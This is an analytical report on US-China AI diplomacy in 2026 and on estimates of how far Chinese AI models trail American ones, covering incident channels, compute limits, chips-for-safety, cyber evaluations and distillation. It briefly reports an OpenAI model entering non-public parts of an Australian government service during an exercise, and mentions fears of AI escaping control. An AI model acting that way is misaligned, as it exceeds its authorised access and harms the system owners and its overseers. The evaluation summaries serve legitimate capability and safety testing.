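Supporters of denial and supporters of chip sales disagree about how the United States can stay ahead of China. A third group, with members in both countries, focuses on dangers that a lead does not remove. They worry that an AI system will escape its developers' control, that terrorists will use one to attack a bank or make a pathogen, or that one government will mistake an accident for an attack by the other. They think the two governments need an agreement about these dangers whichever country is ahead.

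Singer (2026) makes the argument about misuse in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published on the eve of Trump's May visit to Beijing. Singer expected Chinese models soon to match American ones at finding flaws in software. A terrorist will use whichever capable model is easiest to get, and most of the strong Chinese models are open-weight. American safeguards therefore give Washington about seven months to prepare if China lags by seven months, and two years if it lags by two years. Washington will eventually need Beijing's help in either case, but the size of the gap affects how soon.

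The gap matters least for misunderstandings, because even a fairly weak model could cause one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina's newsletter on Chinese views of AI risk. A similar incident has already happened between friendly countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to decide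 whether it was an accident or espionage.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Bessent, by contrast, said after the Shenzhen summit that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. But he also defended talks, so the American government's position in late 2026 was that it could pursue both a lead and talks.

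### The talks so far

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to it at their San Francisco summit. Singer judges that it made no meaningful progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The official tone was warmer, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the exchanges as professional and constructive. The talks produced no published commitments.

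In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina credits this to the Geneva talks, though the two presidents may well have agreed without them. The commitment was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. The presidents did not say what AI may do before the decision, such as detecting a launch or recommending a target. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on specific red lines and then bring in other nuclear powers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

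A second round of the dialogue was due, but neither side put it on the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May but gave no agenda or list of participants. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. According to Fudan University's paper, this shifted the discussion from military rivalry toward a threat both countries face. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, hinted at a wider agenda by saying that one should check the brakes before setting off. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to arrange.

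The talks finally happened in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. The commerce ministry's announcement in Global Times did not describe what the two sides discussed. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed at the meeting in Manhattan on 20 September that the two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls.

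Four days later Xi arrived at the White House. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks that day make Trump's claim about China doubtful. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted as openness to setting some boundaries.

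By 26 September both governments had announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents, but their published texts differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November". Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

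In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave some details of the American agenda (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted no "illusions" about the two countries' differences. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary listed none of these topics, and that nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel.

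Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions comes from Bessent's account of the meeting, which described it as covering "major" military operations but did not specify which ones are major. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

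The exchange due in November may not have taken place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin on what the dialogue should discuss next, still listed it as scheduled for that month on 24 November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it happened. They may regard the Shenzhen conversation as the exchange, because Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

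### Sharing what each side knows

Proposals for agreement range from sharing information and warning each other of accidents to accepting limits on what either country may build. Governments may want these for the same reasons, but the perceived gap in AI capacity between the two countries affects each proposal differently.

Singer would begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Developers use red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem before release. The two countries could compare how they organise these teams. They would not share specialised knowledge, for example in biology, that would make a model more dangerous, or their methods for making a model reveal sensitive data. Singer wants the American government to work closely with AI companies on this, since they know best which details are too sensitive to share. Chan similarly suggests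 starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even that.

Singer thinks Chinese researchers now do serious work of their own, which weakens the objection that a country far ahead has little to learn from such an exchange and more to lose by it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's. The similarity suggests that Americans could check their own findings against Chinese ones, although it involves only one laboratory and does not show that its methods are as good.

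The country that is behind worries that the leader's tests will become everyone's rules. Bessent gave Beijing reason to worry in May, when he said the United States would build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI standards and take them to the world. Cai wants both countries to share reports of safety incidents, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes, but she says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States alone defines. An exchange in which each side publishes its own tests and neither must adopt the other's would meet her demand for reciprocity, and Washington would give up little.

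### Warning each other of accidents

An incident channel has the best chance of surviving a change in the estimates. Bessent proposed one on 20 September, and both governments agreed to it within a week, although they disagreed about almost everything else. Either government may need to tell the other quickly that a model has escaped control and is acting without orders. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the idea to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He added that the two governments still have no shared test for when an incident deserves a warning, and no common understanding of how to respond.

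Some of the details are harder to agree on than the idea. After the September summit, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 set out its aims for the next round of talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first define "major risk" and "severe loss of control". They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. The account also argued that without reports, the two countries would have no cases from which to learn how such risks develop.

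A reporting duty with penalties goes well beyond a hotline. To report an incident, the leader might have to disclose that it has an unreleased model with the capability involved, and American companies hold many such models. The laggard might fear that Washington would use each report as a reason for new restrictions. Whichever country is ahead, a government that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to call it an accident. A warning is therefore more believable if it includes details that the other side can check against its own records, but these are the details both governments least want to share. A voluntary channel limited to a narrow list of incidents, such as a model operating on the other country's networks without permission, would avoid much of this trouble.

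### Agreeing to limits

Neither government has publicly proposed a binding limit on AI development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent, like Anthropic, thinks the lead helps in negotiations. He said in May that the United States could talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead", and that the Chinese were interested in guardrails because of that lead. He may be right about Chinese interest, but the same lead makes Americans less interested, and both governments would have to agree to a shared limit.

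Suppose the two governments consider limiting the compute a developer may use to train one model. They could set the same ceiling for both countries, say 50 units, or each could cut its largest training run by half.

| Largest training run, US / China | Before | One ceiling of 50 | Each cuts by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 100 / 20 | 50 / 20 | 50 / 10 |
| Nearly equal | 100 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 45 |

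If the United States is far ahead, a common ceiling on training runs would halve the American run and leave China's unchanged, which Washington would call unfair. Equal percentage cuts would keep the United States five times ahead, and Beijing would suspect that they were meant to make that lead permanent. The best reason to expect near-equality to help talks is that the two rules would then have almost the same result, leaving much less to argue about.

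Near-equality also gives each side more reason to cheat and to fear that the other will, because a small secret breach could put one of them ahead. A country with five times its rival's AI capacity could ignore a small violation, but near-equals need a stronger guarantee that both are keeping the limit. Whether anyone could check a limit on compute is itself a difficult question.

Misjudging the gap in either direction can spoil a limit. If Chinese developers' largest run is 90 units and American negotiators believe it is 20, they will reject a ceiling of 50 as favoring China, when it would require China to give up 40 units. If the true figure is 20 and they believe it is 90, they may accept the ceiling and halve the largest American run while China gives up nothing. In 2026 the two delegations described the gap differently. Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us", while Fudan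 University's paper cited a lead of only 2.7 percent for the best American model on Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. Neither is a measure of compute, which this limit would restrict.

Chinese experts have their own reasons to suspect a trap. Cai wants cooperation confined to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. She warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her worry is reasonable, since a rule against releasing powerful open-weight models would fall mostly on Chinese companies. She also wants developing countries to help write the rules. The Chinese foreign ministry prefers the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance but is also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.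 through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A country that thinks it is weaker in two-sided talks has an obvious reason to want more countries involved. China has a large share of the world's AI developers, but a UN rule without American consent would still leave out the companies with the most capable models.

A limit on conduct may be easier to agree on than a limit on size. Abiri suggests that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required two months of testing before release, each would release its models two months later and the lag between released models would stay the same. Neither side would need a precise estimate of the other's strength to judge whether the rule was fair. The rule would still burden the two countries unequally if one had better testers, or if developers in only one country could use their untested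 models internally while they waited.

### Chips for safety

In the exchange known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures for its AI. The idea fits what Singer says the Chinese delegation sought in Geneva.

Singer thinks Washington should reject the proposal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He gives the proposal a single sentence and adds that a broader bargain to calm the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. The rest of his article suggests an argument against the deal. If Chinese researchers now take extreme risks seriously for their own reasons, the United States does not have to offer chips to get their interest. Offering them could even do harm, by giving Beijing a reason to hold back on safety until Washington offers more. The deal would also be uneven, because China could quietly abandon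 the safety measures and keep using the chips. And the chips would increase the abilities that the safety measures are supposed to keep in check.

The best reply concerns trust. A Chinese official who sees Washington restrict chips and then ask for safety commitments may conclude that both are meant to hold China back. Fudan University's paper calls chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable" test of whether the two sides are sincere. Chips can be counted as they arrive. The United States could also sell them in instalments, each after China had met a stated commitment, and withhold an instalment if China broke a promise.

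Washington has meanwhile been approving chip sales without asking for any safety commitment. Fudan University's paper cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 chips in total. In return, the US government required a share of the revenue and security testing of the chips on American soil. If Washington is willing to allow the sales anyway, asking for a safety commitment as well looks better than not asking.

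But Beijing restricted H200 purchases despite these approvals, and the offer might fail for the same reasons. The Fudan paper says that the testing requirement raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that Beijing is unlikely to accept conditional approval as a substitute for fair market access. A chips-for-safety deal would add more conditions. Beijing would probably want a lasting change in the rules, which Washington could not easily reverse if China broke its side of the deal.

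The talks have also continued without any such bargain. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and rented compute three days before the Shenzhen summit. Xi still met Trump and, by Trump's account, agreed that some guardrails were desirable. Beijing will evidently discuss AI risks while the controls are in force, but neither government has yet shown that it will make significant concessions on those terms.

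## How far Chinese models are behind

Bessent's "substantially behind us" and the 2.7 percent gap that Fudan University cited could both describe the same models, because the size of the gap depends on which tests an analyst picks and how the analyst combines the results. Governments usually want the gap in months, so a testing body has to combine each model's results on many tests into one score and then convert that score into a date.

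### From test scores to a date

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose them before it had any results, so it could not pick the tests on which V4 did badly. A simple average of the percentages would be a poor summary, because a benchmark on which every model scores above 90% would count as much as one that separates strong models from weak ones.

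CAISI instead uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams with questions of unequal difficulty. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, which for V4 covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Each of the five fields has equal weight.

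CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time (14 to 1).

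| V4 solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a score gap of 51 percentage points on hard tasks and 9 on easy ones. Two models will therefore score close together on a benchmark of mostly easy tasks, even when one is far better.

The factor of 14 should be treated with some care, because no benchmark with a wide gap shows it directly. On the three where V4 trailed most, GPT-5.5's odds were between four and just over five times V4's. Averaging explains part of this. Suppose GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times V4's on every task in a benchmark, and V4 solved half the tasks 99 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. V4 would average 54.5 percent and GPT-5.5 would average 80.5 percent, and the odds calculated from those averages would differ by a factor of only about 3.4. The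 method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field, but V4 is much better at some fields than at others.

The last step is to find out when American models reached V4's ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method. It counts a model as a frontier model if it beats every earlier model from its country, and draws a straight line through the American frontier models since OpenAI's o1, the first that could reason at length. The lag is the time between the Chinese model and the point where the American line reaches the same ability. V4 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

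The statistical error in that figure is small. CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999, so 28 points is less than a month of progress at that pace. The choice of tests and testing conditions can change the estimate by much more.

The date of the measurement can also change the estimated lag. The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. V4 was eight months behind in late April 2026. By mid-June the lag would have reached ten months, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and the lag fell to six months. Evaluators tend to test Chinese models just after release, when the lag is shortest.

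Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured the lag on every day since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index and finds the last time that the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Epoch's data appear to end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3 from April, so the lag was about eight months. These figures cast doubt on some popular accounts of how quickly China has caught up. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having once been up to five years behind. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's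 breakthrough and is now two to three months behind.

All of these figures measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post on Moonshot's Kimi K3, also estimates how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. This forward estimate is longer if the leader has recently made a large jump. Kimi K3 looked about five months behind in July 2026, but the post's trend lines had Chinese models matching Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. A hospital that needs time to repair its software before attackers have a similar model should plan around the forward estimate, although it is much less certain.

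### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

The 2.7 percent gap comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the scores behind it. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point lead is 2.7 percent of the ByteDance model's score.

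Arena's points work like chess ratings, and a 400-point lead also multiplies the odds by ten. A 39-point lead is therefore small, and users would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score is almost meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, every comparison between models would come out the same, but the lead would fall to 1.6 percent. Calculated the same way, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 on CAISI's scale is 58 percent. Arena also measures what people like, and two answers to an everyday question may please a user equally even if one of the models could do far harder work.

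Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, also publishes the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. According to China Daily, it was about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap is larger on the index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, the October successor to Kimi K3, scored 46 to 47 on that index, 11 to 12 points below the best closed models, or about a fifth lower. A smaller gap on one index shows that Chinese models improved on the tasks in that index, but it cannot be converted into months without the dates and scores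 of earlier American models.

### What the tests found in 2026

Chinese developers have tended to rate their models higher than independent testers have. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 two months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. But when CAISI ran a private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent.

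Estimates of how far Kimi K3 is behind depend heavily on the index used, even when outsiders make them. scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. More than half of the first index consists of tasks for AI agents and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. Epoch's index uses item response theory, so hard tests on which few models do well carry more information. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the most generous assessment, writing that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

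The most detailed work covers hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two leading open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and V4, are both Chinese. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched American models that were four months old, and V4 matched one that was five months old. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

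In the same month, the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each, the model receives the flawed version and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which the model must take over in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

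| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the full attack on a simulated network once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The network had no defenders, so Kimi K3's one success does not show that it could break into a well-guarded company. The American ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's count of full attacks come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

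The newest result favours China and puts the lag at a little over four months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The result may understate what Moonshot can do, because *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin 2026) reports that Moonshot did this by cutting hacking data.

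Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed models on average between January and May 2026. In Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking tests.

| Source and date | Model | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, April 2026 | V4 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 |
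| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 | 16 benchmarks, some private | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, some private | 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Barry, undated | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks | Just over 4 |
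| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model each day | Epoch index | 7 on average |

### Tests, prompts and budgets

Public tests tend to make the lag look shorter. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. V4 may have seen the public problems, or similar ones, in training. But PortBench is also harder for every model except the very best, and harder tests spread scores out. CAISI's results cannot separate these two explanations.

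A cleaner check is to compare a model's scores on two editions of the same test, one of which appeared after its training. The blogger gleech points to Yi, an older model from the Chinese company 01.AI, which lost 8 percentage points, a quarter of its score, on new versions of a school mathematics test, the largest drop of any model tested. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected a similar problem with Moonshot's Kimi K3, writing that its brittleness "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning training aimed at the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and cites no test of his own. American developers also have reasons to train toward public benchmarks, so the practice would distort estimates of the lag only to the extent that it inflates one country's scores more than the other's.

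Developers can also choose which tests to publish. Moonshot listed 35 for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking or long documents, and none seriously tested mathematics.

Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best work out of it, makes the lag look longer. An evaluator may not know which settings and prompts suit a foreign model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent higher on mathematics when CAISI used the prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai. CAISI therefore used that prompt, and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's own results. UK AISI made no special effort to tune the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

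Limits on tokens probably lengthen the lag too. CAISI stops a model after 500,000 tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and after a million on PortBench, counting every token the model writes but only a fraction of those it reads. A model that reasons longer runs out sooner, and scaling01 judges Kimi K3's reasoning less efficient than that of American models. A limit in dollars would shorten the lag. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4. Repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. With a success rate of one in ten, like Kimi K3's on the simulated network, ten attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. In a real network, the failures might alert the defenders.

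CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls and has an interest in how far behind China appears. When CAISI published its first test of DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's estimates of the lag are among the longest in the table, but the British institute's results for GLM-5.2 overlap with its figures. CAISI also used Z.ai's own prompt, which an evaluator trying to make China look weak would have had little reason to do.

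### Models that nobody outside can test

Every figure so far compares released models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), one participant argued that the lag was under two months because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Opus 4.6 from February. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February and guessed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, which would make the true gap about six months. Similarly, scaling01 thought that public comparisons understate the American lead, partly because American companies spend longer on safety tests, which might add another month.

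Chinese developers may also be starting to hold back capabilities. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and EconoTimes reported in December on a document attributed to DeepSeek that would sort new models into three release tiers based on how they compare with the best open-weight models and the global frontier. If DeepSeek kept its strongest models private, public tests would begin to overstate China's lag.

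### How much of the progress is distillation

American accusations of distillation became more specific during 2026. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in a memorandum. The State Department sent its diplomats a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the matter with foreign governments. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of training it on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5 and of possessing restricted Nvidia chips.

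Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the fullest Chinese reply, rejects the word "theft" and accuses the Americans of double standards. It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built well-known models on GPT outputs, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle writers' claims that it had downloaded millions of pirated books. It also cites Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model. That example is weaker, because Cursor built Composer 2 on the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is different from training on another model's answers.

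The essay does not deny that Chinese companies have trained on American models' outputs, but it argues that this cannot account for the companies' progress, because a model's answers do not reveal its architecture or how to run it cheaply. DeepSeek, for example, developed its own methods for handling long texts with less computation. This is a good argument about efficiency, but the lag is a gap in ability, and a model can learn a good deal of that ability from another model's answers.

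Fable could have made only a limited contribution to Kimi K3, because Anthropic released it just 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In that time Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. It could plausibly have done this for a last round of training on particular skills, but 37 days is much too short for most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

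The Decoder sees support for the accusation in Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about it, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. But it was also weak on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics, so its filters probably don't explain that weakness. Three months later K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the simulated networks, so Moonshot found some way to teach hacking. Distillation would produce uneven results, but so would ordinary training that concentrated on programming and office work.

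Nobody has published a calculation of how many months of progress Chinese developers have gained from distillation. Chhabra's estimate for Anthropic implies that distillation halved the American lead, but he did not show how he calculated it. The blogger scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation began. The blogger considers this a weak estimate. Chinese developers might also have improved faster because following a path that others have found is easier than finding it, and because index scores rise more slowly near the top.

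### The range that survives

Across a broad set of tests, the best Chinese models released in 2026 were about four to eight months behind the best released American ones when they came out. CAISI's estimate for V4 is at the top of that range, and the results for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index and K3.1 Pro on the simulated networks are near the bottom. Estimates below three months come from tests the developers chose or from indexes weighted toward everyday programming and agent work, and they are fair for the tasks they cover. Longer estimates are based on either unreleased American models or a forecast of when China will reach the current American level, which for Mythos Preview was 8 to 11 months.

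It is harder to tell whether the lag shrank during 2026. Most estimates after V4 put it at less than eight months, but they cover different models and tests, and Epoch's record shows that the lag can change by several months and then change back. UK AISI used a similar approach in July and December and concluded that the gap in hacking had "broadly held".

The lag is smallest in school and contest mathematics, science questions and ordinary programming. V4 was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, and in late 2025 CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one of them. There was no lag on some specialised work. Kimi K3 led every other model, including Fable 5, in a public contest to build web pages, and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

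The score gaps are largest in hacking, unfamiliar software and abstract puzzles. V4 solved 32 percent of CAISI's hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with partly private puzzles, V4 scored 46 and GPT-5.5 scored 79. CAISI's first comparison, in September 2025, also found DeepSeek furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models still trailed in more demanding reasoning and in using tools.

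Chinese models score far below American ones in hacking, but they are not especially far behind in time. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. American models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a Chinese model only a few months behind could score far lower. Kimi K3 had not yet matched that jump in July, when it failed to take full control through any of the 41 flaws. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro had largely caught up by October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

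## How much computing power China has and can make

Nobody outside China can count the chips in Chinese data centres, so analysts estimate each source of supply separately and add the results. The most complete attempt is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. He was 90 percent confident that the figure was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

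Zakaria measures a chip's computing power by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This measure ignores memory, so it undervalues some chips. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but Zakaria thinks it may be better than the H100 for running trained models.

### Chips that Chinese companies bought legally

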